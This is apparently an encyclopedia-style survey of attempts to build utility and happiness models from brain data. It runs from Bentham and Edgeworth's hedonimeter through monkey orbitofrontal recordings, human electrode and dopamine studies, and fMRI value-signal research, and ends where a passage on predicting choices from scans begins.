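# Formal models of human preference and happiness drawn from brain data, and their limits

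## Utility, pleasure and what brain measurements record

A formal model of preference assigns a number to each thing a person could choose, with higher numbers for the things the person prefers. A formal model of happiness assigns a number to how the person feels. Economists have usually built models of preference from people's choices, and psychologists have usually built models of happiness from ratings and questionnaires. Researchers in neuroeconomics, a field that joins economics, psychology and neuroscience, have tried to build such models from brain activity. The idea that a measurable quantity underlies choice or feeling is much older than brain scanners, and so are the main objections to it.

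### From adding pleasures to ranking options

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted legislators to weigh acts by the pleasure and pain they produce. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he held that a pleasure counts for more if it is more intense, lasts longer, is more certain or comes sooner. To judge a whole act, he also asked what further pleasures or pains would follow and how many people the act would affect. His method was to subtract each person's pains from their pleasures and add up the results for everyone affected. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision, and he had no way to measure intensity. He observed that buyers of land consider how long, how surely and how soon they will hold an estate, but never the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it.

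In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would record the intensity of a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. Happiness between two dates is then the area between the curve and the zero line. Edgeworth's unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he treated all such increases as equal. If somebody preferred one of them to another, he argued, the preferred one would have to contain more pleasure, and so would consist of at least two noticeable steps. He conceded that this was no real deduction and called the equality "a first principle incapable of proof". According to Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, Edgeworth thought that new developments in "physio-psychology" would make a working hedonimeter possible.

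William Stanley Jevons, another pioneer of mathematical economics, had already denied in 1871 that anyone could compare feelings across people. He argued that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that if the ratio were the same for every feeling, nobody could ever discover the difference (quoted in Levy and Peart, 2016, *The Inscrutability of the Mind*). Edgeworth replied that people face the same sort of difficulties when they compare their own pleasures at different times.

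Later economists gave up more than comparisons between people. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen credited the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto with showing that an economist can construct a person's scale of preferences from observed conduct, but that many utility functions fit the same scale. After this "ordinal revolution", as Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe it, economists treated choices as the data that mattered and were reluctant to admit any richer notion of utility. *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility* (Dimand, 2023) recounts how Fisher and Frisch, both behaviourist in approach, still tried to measure how much an extra unit of income is worth to people, partly because they wanted a principle of just taxation.

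A ranking shows the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. Suppose Ana prefers a mango to a peach and a peach to an apple. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. On an ordinal scale, as Narens (1981) defines it, any transformation that keeps the order is allowed, so the size of the gap between two numbers means nothing. Averages mean nothing either, because a coin flip between the mango and the apple has an average of 2 with the first set of numbers, the same as the peach, and 50.5 with the second.

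In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used probabilities to recover the sizes of the gaps between utilities, an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had put forward in 1926. Suppose Ana can choose between a certain peach and a lottery that pays a mango with probability p and an apple otherwise, and she is indifferent when p is 0.8. If the apple has utility 0 and the mango 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the peach must also have utility 0.8. If the apple has utility 10 and the mango 20, the peach has utility 18. On both scales, the step from apple to peach is four times the step from peach to mango, and a scale that allows such comparisons of differences is called cardinal. The zero point and the unit remain free, so if u represents Ana's preferences, a·u + b does too, for any positive a and any b. The mango's utility is 1.25 times the peach's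 on the first scale and 1.11 times on the second, so neither ratio shows how many peaches a mango is worth.

This construction works only if preferences meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out. The person can compare any two options (completeness), and the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). Some mixture of the best and worst of three options is always as good as the middle one (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third prize, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them (independence). People often violate independence. In a version of an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.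 The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits both choices.

Even if a person's choices are perfectly consistent, their utility function cannot be compared with someone else's. Ben and Ana might be indifferent at exactly the same odds, even if Ben finds all three fruits delightful and Ana finds them barely edible. Choices do not determine the unit of utility, and whether brain data could do so is a separate and hard problem.

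Scholars also disagree about what a utility function describes. Many economists hold that preference is just a pattern of choice, in which case a brain scan cannot correct it. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take preference to be a judgment that explains choice, and on that view brain activity might be evidence about it. Bernheim (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, starts from the economists' view and treats utility functions as constructs for summarising behaviour. He writes choice as y = f(x, ω), where x stands for observed conditions such as prices and income, and ω for everything unobserved. Neuroscientists break f into two steps, in which conditions produce neural activity and that activity, together with the conditions, produces the choice. An economist who wants only the link from prices to purchases can, in principle, estimate it without measuring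 neural activity. Bernheim still sees a use for brain data when the ideal choice data do not exist, which is often the case in practice.

### Four kinds of utility

In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argued that economists had been too quick to drop feeling from the concept of utility. They separated decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, how pleasant or painful the outcome is. For example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. Every morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so the toasters have equal decision utility despite very different experienced utility. Two further concepts link feeling to choice. Predicted utility is what a person believes an experience will feel like, and remembered utility is how the person judges it afterwards.

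People with normal memories show a milder version of the gap. In one experiment that Kahneman and his co-authors review, 32 people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter let the temperature rise to 15°C. Asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. Among the 21 people whose pain clearly eased during the extra half-minute, 17 chose it. Their average pain rating fell from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. If it fell steadily, the extra time added about 190 rating-points times seconds to Edgeworth's area of pain. The choice makes sense only if people chose from memory. Remembered utility tends to follow the average of the worst moment and the last one, and the milder ending lowered that average.

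A study of colonoscopy patients found the same neglect of duration outside the laboratory. The procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied widely in length, but length had a correlation of only 0.03 with the patients' overall ratings, compared with 0.67 for the average of peak and final pain. Kahneman and colleagues warn that all these episodes were short and the people in them were passive, so the exact pattern may not apply to a holiday or a career.

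What should replace the faulty memory? Their answer is total utility, which an observer computes from a moment-by-moment record of feeling, or instant utility. They start from three axioms. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience leaves its total unchanged. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. Given some technical conditions, these hold exactly when the ranking of experiences follows

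U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and assigns 0 to the neutral state. The ratings need only get the order and the neutral point right, because v does the rest. If adding the same amount of instant utility to two experiences, for equally long, never changes their ranking, v drops out and the total is Edgeworth's plain area. Skyrms and Narens (2018), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, point out that time here does the job that chance does for von Neumann and Morgenstern, and does it better. The result is a ratio scale, which leaves only the unit free, so that "twice as much pleasure" has a meaning.

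The argument depends mainly on the third axiom. Reading a book in the afternoon is more welcome after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, so the parts of a day do not obviously have separate values. Kahneman and his co-authors reply that the effect of the morning is already reflected in how the afternoon feels, provided that the measure of instant utility captures everything relevant. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) expresses doubt that many stretches of life both meet this condition and are independent of the episodes around them. A brain-based measure of instant utility would have to meet the same two requirements.

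### What the instruments record

Functional MRI measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a small region become more active, more blood flows in and changes the balance of oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor haemoglobin, which the scanner detects because the two differ magnetically. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal peaks roughly five seconds after the activity and takes ten seconds or more to fade, so the signals from events close together overlap. Typical scans divide the brain into cubes two or three millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, and cover the whole brain every second or two. The method's main advantage for studying preference and happiness is that it can measure activity in deep structures such as the ventral striatum in healthy volunteers.

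Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltages of a few millionths of a volt, which arise when large numbers of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are active together. Deep regions contribute little to the signal. EEG can track changes from one millisecond to the next, but researchers can usually locate a source only to within a centimetre or more, because the skull smears the signal and many different arrangements of sources inside the head would produce the same pattern on the scalp.

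Electrodes inside the brain come closest to the cells. A fine wire next to a neuron detects its electrical impulses, each about a millisecond long, while larger contacts pick up the combined activity of a population within a few millimetres. Electrodes record only a small part of the brain, and implanting them requires surgery. Most single-neuron studies of choice therefore use monkeys, and the human recordings come mainly from patients who have electrodes for medical reasons. Findings from one species are hard to apply to the other. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, notes that the monkey studies centre on the orbitofrontal cortex and the human scans on the neighbouring vmPFC, which belongs to a different network.

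### From a signal to a number

A paper that reports a "value signal" may have shown that brain activity correlates with value, or that value can be predicted from brain activity. In the first and more common design, researchers already have a value for each option, from bids, ratings or choices, and test whether activity in some part of the brain rises and falls with it. In the second, they fit a decoder to some of the trials and measure how well it predicts the values in the remaining trials. A correlation can be convincing and still be nearly useless for prediction. With 400 independent trials, a correlation of 0.2 between activity and value would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Yet it accounts for only 4% of the variation in value, and using it would reduce the typical prediction error by about 2%.

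A decoder may succeed because the brain activity it uses reflects something correlated with value, such as how much attention an option attracts or whether the picture shows cake, rather than value itself. Petracca cites the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli's complaint that "neural utility" was supposed to make decision utility and experienced utility more precise, but has become a third construct alongside them.

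One quantity that researchers look for in the brain is neither of these utilities. A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. The usual formula comes from temporal-difference learning, a method by which a learner updates its predictions step by step:

δ = r + d·V(next) − V(current).

Here r is the reward received in this step, V is the total future reward that the learner predicts from a given situation, and d is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a thirsty animal expects little, V = 2, until a tone signals that juice is coming and raises V to 10. No juice has come yet, so with d = 0.9 the error δ at the tone is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. When juice worth 10 then arrives and nothing more is due, the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The same juice without a warning would have produced a large positive error. A brain signal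 that follows δ therefore reflects surprise about reward, not the worth of the juice or the pleasure of drinking it.

Kahneman's distinction raises two questions about brain data. Can brain measurements yield a function for what a person wants, and can they yield one for how happy the person is? Answering one does not necessarily answer the other, because the brain processes behind wanting something and liking it can operate separately.

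## Recordings from neurons during choice

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that were choosing between juices. They inferred each juice's value to the animal from its choices alone, then looked for neurons whose firing followed those values. Most later work on value and neurons uses some version of their experiment.

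### Pricing one juice in drops of another

On each trial, coloured squares on a screen show the monkey the amounts of two juices on offer, and after a delay it looks towards the offer it wants. Juice A is the one it prefers when the amounts are equal. The experimenters vary the amounts, plot how often the monkey chooses B against the ratio of B to A, and fit an S-shaped curve. The ratio at which the curve crosses 50% is the relative value of the two juices, ρ. The steeper the curve, the more consistently the monkey chooses the offer worth more to it.

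Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, describe a session in which ρ was 4.1, so one drop of A was worth 4.1 drops of B. With a drop of B as the unit, any offer in that session has a value:

| Offer | Likelier choice | Value of A offered | Value of B offered | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 3 B | A | 4.1 | 3 | 4.1 |
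| 1 A or 6 B | B | 4.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 A or 6 B | A | 8.2 | 6 | 8.2 |

A neuron that fires at the same rate for the first two offers and faster for the third is tracking the value of A. If its rate climbs steadily down the table, it is tracking the value of whatever the monkey chose, and if it fires for the first and third offers but not the second, it is signalling that the monkey chose A. The researchers used regression to test each neuron against many candidate variables, including the total value on offer and the difference between the two values. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that three kinds of cell best described the population: offer value cells, chosen value cells and cells for the identity of the chosen juice. Their firing did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared or which way the monkey had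 to look.

Offer value and chosen value responses were about equally common. In a lecture, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) counted 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses, where a response is the activity of one cell in one part of the trial. At any moment, only a minority of cells carry any one signal. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* (2021) reports that just after the offer appears, chosen value cells make up 14.3% of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and 13.7% in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region further back on the brain's inner surface.

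Researchers dispute whether the cells fall into types. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) grouped 2,047 responses from 1,008 neurons by shape alone and found distinct clusters. They then looked for the four variables that best matched the clusters, and found the value of A, the value of B, the chosen value and the chosen juice. However, a set of just two variables scored highest on their criterion, and another group had found no clusters in monkeys choosing between gambles. Onken and colleagues suspect that this group tested the wrong variables.

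Offer value cells are weaker evidence for subjective value than chosen value cells. Within a session, the value of juice A is just the number of drops multiplied by a constant, so a cell that tracked only the number of drops would respond the same way. Chosen value cells put drops of both juices on one scale, using the monkey's own exchange rate. Changes in appetite provide another test. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, let monkeys drink until some rewards had lost more of their appeal than others. The neurons' responses changed with the monkeys' choices, even though the amounts on offer stayed the same. In recordings published in 2026, offer value cells also reflected the animals' attitude to risk, and the signal changed between sessions along with the animals' behaviour.

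Other experiments extended the result to different kinds of goods, as a common currency would require. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review recordings in which orbitofrontal neurons combined the amount of juice with its delay or with the effort needed to get it. In one study, male macaques gave up some juice to see pictures of female hindquarters, and the neurons' activity reflected this trade-off. In rats, however, separate groups of cells respond to the amount of food and to the delay, which would be unexpected if the brain measured value on a single scale.

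In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that a neuron tracking the value of apple juice, for example, responded the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water, a property they called menu invariance. If the value of each good does not depend on the alternatives, and the animal picks the good with the higher value, it cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Menu invariance would therefore explain why preferences are usually transitive. The 2026 recordings found the same stability when the number of options changed. Transitive choices do not require menu invariance, however, because an animal can make them even if all its values shift with the menu, as long as their order stays the same.

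### One firing rate, several values

A neuron can fire only so fast, yet the goods an animal meets differ enormously in value. Orbitofrontal neurons deal with this by range adaptation. Padoa-Schioppa summarised the response of a value cell as

r = r₀ + Δr · V/ΔV,

where r₀ is the firing rate for a worthless offer, Δr is the span of rates the cell can use, V is the value of the offer and ΔV is the range of values in the current setting, counted from zero. Take a cell with r₀ = 5 and Δr = 20 spikes per second. When offers range from 0 to 2, an offer worth 1 produces 5 + 20 × 1/2 = 15 spikes per second. When they range from 0 to 10, the same 15 spikes per second stand for an offer worth 5.

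This adaptation ought to distort choice. Rustichini and colleagues consider a monkey offered up to two drops of juice A and up to five of juice B. If the monkey compares the firing of the two groups of cells, one drop of A, halfway up its range, matches 2.5 drops of B. If the range of B doubles to ten drops, one drop of A should match five drops of B, doubling the relative value of the juices. In 220 sessions, the researchers halved or doubled one juice's range between two blocks of trials, and the relative value hardly changed. The ratio of the relative values in the two blocks averaged 1.006, whereas uncorrected adaptation predicts 2.

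Some later stage of the circuit must therefore undo the adaptation, and the researchers suggest that connections from the value cells grow stronger or weaker in proportion to the range. The adaptation still helps the animal make fewer mistakes, because it lets noisy cells spread the available values over all their firing rates. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) found in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* that the adaptation is incomplete. This makes it harder to infer a value from a firing rate, since the full formula requires both the range and the degree to which the cell has adjusted to it.

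A second mechanism, divisive normalization, makes the response to one option depend on the others present at the same moment. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found it in the lateral intraparietal cortex, an area involved in directing the eyes. In its simplest form, the response to option 1 of two is

R₁ = K · V₁/(σ + V₁ + V₂),

with K and σ constant. Let K be 100 spikes per second and σ be 10. An option worth 10 next to another worth 10 produces 100 × 10/30, or about 33 spikes per second. An option worth 20 next to one worth 30 produces 100 × 20/60, which is the same rate.

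Normalization cannot by itself reverse a preference, because all the options share a denominator, but it can make the choice harder. The firing rates for options worth 12 and 10 differ by about 6 spikes per second when only those two are offered, but by only about 4 when a third option worth 20 is added. If the noise stays the same, errors should become more common. Louie and colleagues later reported that effect in people choosing snacks, but Gluth and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and did not find it.

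It is also unclear how far normalization extends to the brain's main value regions. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) reports that 28% of neurons in that region responded to the value of a risky option relative to a safe one. This pattern held when monkeys chose freely but largely disappeared when only one option offered a reward. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) concludes that dividing by the value of the other options is a poor account of how people learn values, and describes the evidence for such division in the brain's value regions as scant. The findings of menu invariance and normalization come from different regions and tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a value signal found in one region may not follow the rule found in another.

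### Damaging, silencing and stimulating the cells

Neurons may track value without influencing choice. The oldest way to test for such influence is to study choices after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. Experimenters feed a monkey its fill of one food and then let it choose between that food and another. A healthy monkey switches to the other food, but a monkey without its central orbitofrontal cortex switches much less. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, also disturbs such choices, while damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus or several other frontal areas does not. They add that people with orbitofrontal damage more often make circular choices between foods than healthy people do, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

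From this they conclude that the region's primary function is to compute subjective value. But they also review a finding that monkeys with the same damage keep their basic food preferences. This fits the claim badly, because something else in the brain must still be able to rank foods.

Electrical stimulation offers finer control than a lesion. Padoa-Schioppa's group at Washington University in St. Louis describes two experiments on macaques in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020). A weak current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices in a predictable direction, and a strong one made choices more erratic. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers without changing their values. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal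 cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues used a drug to silence orbitofrontal neurons. Their monkeys took longer to choose and picked the worse option more often, but only when the two options were close in value.

The rodent results conflict. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues used light to silence the lateral orbital area while mice chose between juices. The relative value of the juices fluctuated erratically and choices became more variable. Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues had used a similar method on rats choosing between food pellets, and found that silencing the lateral (2017) or medial (2018) orbitofrontal cortex did not disrupt their choices.

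This null result could mean that the light spared too many cells, or that rats that have made the same choices for weeks no longer need to work out any values. Gardner and colleagues tested the second explanation in 2020 by offering rats familiar pairs of pellets in new amounts and new pairs of familiar pellets. Even untreated rats were slow to settle on a preference within a new pair, and silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex made them slower. All the rats coped well with new amounts of familiar pairs. The region may therefore be necessary for working out a new preference but not for acting on an established one. That would reconcile some of the evidence, but it would not explain the results from the mice, which had also had plenty of practice.

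### Predicting a choice from a few dozen cells

If orbitofrontal neurons carry a monkey's preferences, a decoder should be able to predict the monkey's choices from their activity. Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025), in *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, tested this with the aim of developing devices that would act on a user's wishes. They reanalysed 23 recording sessions from two macaques, with about 28 neurons per session on average. The monkeys looked at two pictures one after the other, each worth between one and five drops of juice, and pressed a lever to choose. The decoder used each neuron's spike counts in twelve 50-millisecond slices, from just before the monkey saw the second picture until 400 milliseconds after.

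The program predicted which picture the monkey would take. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program earns a point for each correct answer and adjusts itself to earn more. They then tested it on trials from the same session that were not used in training. It was right more than 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two pictures were worth the same number of drops, accuracy was lower but still above chance.

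The trials with equal rewards matter most. When the rewards differed by two drops or more, the monkeys nearly always took the larger one, so anyone who knew what the pictures were worth could have predicted those choices without neural recordings. When the rewards were equal, that knowledge didn't help, and a correct prediction had to come from something in the monkey's brain at that moment. The decoder could have been using activity that reflected value, the decision itself, or a lingering interest in one picture.

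Rouse and colleagues could recover the value of each picture from the decoder's internal state, which suggests that the decoder used value to some extent. A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into classes, predicted the choices about as well as the more elaborate software. The researchers could also predict choices about 300 milliseconds sooner by having the program forecast the neurons' activity, but only if they specified which pictures the monkey was looking at.

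Each decoder was trained on one set of cells from one session. The study used only existing recordings, so no monkey used a decoder to control anything. The decoders predict one choice between two pictures that stand for amounts of juice, which is much less than ranking goods the monkey has not yet seen.

### Electrodes and dopamine probes in people

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and many patients agree to take part in experiments. Lopez-Persem and colleagues (2020) asked such patients to rate pictures. Fast electrical activity in the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex was higher the more a person liked a picture, across different categories of picture and even when the question was not about liking. A common currency should have these properties, and the findings support fMRI studies that report similar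 signals. However, the electrodes pick up thousands of cells at once, so they cannot show whether people have the cell types found in monkeys.

Aquino and colleagues (2023) recorded single neurons in patients as they chose between options that differed in expected reward, uncertainty and novelty. A signal that combined these into one value for each option appeared in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare actions, but not in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where neurons mostly reflected the chosen option after the decision. If that pattern holds, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where human brain scans most often show value, may reflect the result of a choice more than it supplies the inputs. However, the patients' medical needs determined where electrodes were placed, and the study did not cover the central orbitofrontal area that Padoa-Schioppa studies.

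Surgery for Parkinson's disease lets researchers measure dopamine in people who are awake and making decisions. Kishida and colleagues (2016) lowered a fine carbon electrode into the striatum of 17 patients who were betting on a simulated stock market. Dopamine followed a combination of the reward prediction error, which animal studies had led them to expect, and how much better or worse the patient would have done with a different bet. Dopamine could therefore fall after a gain if the patient had bet little and would have won more with a larger bet.

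Batten and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine and serotonin in the substantia nigra, in the midbrain, while four patients accepted or rejected offers to split a sum of money. Dopamine tracked how each offer differed from the previous one, and serotonin tracked the size of the current offer. This suggests that a model of preference built on dopamine alone would track surprise and missed chances, while serotonin would better reflect the value of the offer itself. Both studies use a statistical model to estimate the chemicals from electrical currents, and the patients have a disease that destroys dopamine neurons, so the results may not apply to healthy people.

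### The case against value as the default

Benjamin Hayden, who records from neurons in monkeys, and Yael Niv, who studies how animals and people learn from reward, reject the usual reading of this evidence. In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2021), they argue that the brain does not by default choose by putting options on a common cardinal scale and comparing them. They do not deny that neural activity correlates with value, but they say a utility function can summarise choices accurately even if nothing in the brain corresponds to it. In the juice session described earlier, a monkey that took A unless it saw roughly four times as much B, and made errors near that boundary, would produce the same curve without assigning a value to anything.

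Hayden and Niv also argue that a supposed value signal may reflect attention or a planned movement, because animals look longer at valuable things and prepare to reach for them. Attention does affect these signals. McGinty, Rangel and Newsome (2016) found that orbitofrontal cells carried more information about a picture's value when the monkey looked near it.

Human behaviour gives a different reason for doubt, because people's preferences depend on how an experimenter asks for them. In a gamble used by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott in 1979, one bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. Another gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. No single set of values can produce both answers. The psychologist Paul Slovic and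 others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever feature of the question stands out, such as the probability when they choose a bet or the dollar amount when they price one.

In place of values, Hayden and Niv propose heuristics, which are simple rules such as going by the most important feature alone, and policies that an animal learns directly. A policy gives the probability of each action. In a standard version, each action a has a strength h(a), and the learner picks it with probability

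π(a) = e^h(a) / Σ e^h,

where the sum runs over all the actions. After choosing a and receiving reward r, the learner changes h(a) by α(r − r̄)(1 − π(a)), where r̄ is the average reward so far and α the speed of learning, and it shifts the other strengths the opposite way. Suppose one lever pays two drops and another pays one. With practice the gap between their strengths keeps growing, until the learner almost always presses the better lever. The same happens if the levers pay five drops and one. A neuron that followed h would rise with the reward and look like a value cell, but its firing would not show how much better one lever is.

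Defenders of this proposal still need to explain where the learner gets a single number r for every outcome. To learn from both apple juice and grape juice, the learner must have values for the two on one scale, so the proposal would only move the common currency from choosing to learning.

Some of the recordings are also evidence against the view that monkeys choose between action plans. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, made some eye movements harder than others and showed the offers before the monkey could know where to look. Orbitofrontal cells signalled the chosen juice before the targets appeared, so the monkeys had decided between juices rather than movements. Gardner's rats handled new amounts as well as familiar ones, which is hard to explain by rules tied to particular offers. The stimulation experiments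 are even harder to explain by attention alone, although a current that drew the monkey's attention to one offer might also bias its choice.

Inconsistent choices do not rule out that the brain assigns values to options. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) reports that monkeys offered two juices in sequence tend to favour the second. The bias arose while the brain was comparing the offers, after it had valued them. An observer who saw only the choices would infer the wrong values, and neural recordings might correct the error. Recordings may not solve the problem for a human gambler who gives two prices for the same bet, because the gambler's valuations themselves seem to change with the question asked.

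A more conciliatory reply is that value is an output the orbitofrontal network computes from an option's features when the option is presented. In simulated networks of this kind, the population carries value, while single units correlate with it strongly, weakly or negatively, much as real neurons do. If modellers delete some of the connections, the network begins to make circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A), like the patients with orbitofrontal damage. This account accepts that preferences are constructed but still gives value a role in choice. It does not settle how many choices depend on that output. The rats kept to their established preferences when their lateral orbitofrontal cortex was silenced, which suggests that some choices do not.

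## Predicting choices from brain scans

When people in a scanner look at snacks, money or other goods they might get, the BOLD signal in two brain regions tends to rise with how much they want each item. These regions are the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and the ventral striatum, a deep region that receives dopamine. Most of the studies behind this finding are small, so the best evidence comes from pooling them. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 studies, with 3,857 participants in total and a median of 17 per study.

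For every point in the brain, the researchers calculated the percentage of studies that reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres. Among the 200 studies in which some activity rose with value, 42% had a peak near the same point in the left striatum and 23.5% near the same point in the vmPFC. Counting peaks anywhere in each region raises the figures to 72.5% for the striatum and 56% for the vmPFC. Only 77 studies found activity that fell as value rose, and just 12 of those found it in the vmPFC. These percentages measure how well studies agree on the location of an effect, but not how strong the effect is or how well it would predict a choice.

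Some regions that respond to rewards do not track value. In the anterior insula, a fold of cortex behind the temples, activity rises with the size of a reward and with the size of a penalty. This suggests that the region reflects how much an outcome matters or how arousing it is. An experiment that offers only rewards cannot distinguish this pattern from one that tracks value. Bartra and colleagues found the same pattern in the upper and rear parts of the striatum, while activity in the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum mostly just rose with value.

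In those two regions the rise appeared both when people faced a decision and when they received an outcome, and for money as well as for rewards such as food and drink. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher had argued from a similar overlap that the brain has a common currency. To choose between an apple and two dollars, a person has to compare them somehow, and activity in part of the vmPFC rises with the value of both. Hayden and Niv reject the premise that choice requires a common scale. Even if the premise is right, the overlap is not enough to establish a common currency, because separate groups of neurons for food and for money, a few millimetres apart, would produce the same map. For the same reason, the overlap between choosing and receiving does not show that decision utility and experienced utility are one quantity. A common currency also requires things of equal worth to produce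 equal signals.

### One region, a shifting scale

Cross, Webb and O’Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, tested the last requirement with bundles of goods. Fourteen people bid between $0 and $20 for foods, other consumer goods and pairs of these, under rules that made honest bidding the best strategy. Each person then completed more than 900 trials over three days of scanning. In each trial, they chose between the goods on offer, either a single item or a pair, and a sum of money equal to their median bid for that category.

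People valued pairs at less than the sum of their parts. The best straight-line fit, in dollars, was

value of pair = 0.83 + 0.73·v₁ + 0.73·v₂,

so two items worth $4 each were worth about $6.67 together. For two copies of the same item the weights fell to 0.61, as economists would expect, because a second bag of crisps is usually worth less than the first. A curved function based on divisive normalization fitted the bids better than the straight line.

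The researchers found no region that responded only to the value of single items or only to the value of pairs. A decoder trained on single items could predict the values of pairs from several prefrontal regions, including the vmPFC. However, vmPFC activity followed an item's value relative to other single items, or a pair's value relative to other pairs, more closely than it followed the bid in dollars. People bid an average of $3.34 for single foods (standard deviation $3.30) and $5.96 for pairs (standard deviation $4.44). A snack worth $4 is therefore 0.2 standard deviations above average, while a pair worth $4 is 0.44 below. If activity follows relative value, the snack produces a stronger signal than the pair, although the person would pay the same for either.

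The items and pairs came in random order, so the rescaling must have happened from one trial to the next. The decoders still worked because Cross and colleagues scored them by correlation, which is unaffected by changes in the zero point and the unit. But as with range adaptation in monkeys, nobody could work out a dollar value from the signal without knowing the context.

A brain signal for "value" can reflect different quantities. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a review by Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), separates the value of an outcome (winning $20) from the value of an option (a 50% chance of winning $20), and both from the difference in value between two options, which guides the choice. If the alternative is worth nothing, the option's value equals the difference, so researchers cannot tell which of the two brain activity follows. In the bundle experiment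 the alternative was worth something, so the researchers could compare them. The rescaled value of the offer explained vmPFC activity better than the difference between the bid and the money did.

People with anorexia nervosa provide another test, because they prefer low-fat, low-sugar foods even when starving. In *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice*, Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2025) scanned 30 patients and 29 healthy volunteers while they chose between foods they had rated beforehand. The two groups wanted different foods, but people in both chose in line with their own ratings. Activity in the vmPFC rose weakly with those ratings, and the researchers found no difference between the groups.

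This evidence is weak because the 94% interval for the overall effect runs from −0.05 to 4.83, which just includes zero, and the interval for the difference between groups is wide enough to include a large one. If the result holds, vmPFC activity tracks what patients want even when what they want endangers them, and a preference model fitted to that activity would reproduce their preference for low-fat food. The groups did differ in the striatum, where activity rose with the time patients spent deciding about food. But the researchers learned which foods the patients preferred from their ratings and choices, not from the scans.

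### Predicting choices from scans made without choosing

Predicting choices is a harder test than finding brain activity that follows known values. In 2007 Brian Knutson and colleagues showed people products and prices, and used brain activity in the seconds before each decision to predict whether they would buy. Scans taken as people decide are of little help where choice data are missing, which is where Bernheim thought brain data could be useful. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, therefore asked whether scans taken when people weren't choosing could predict their later choices.

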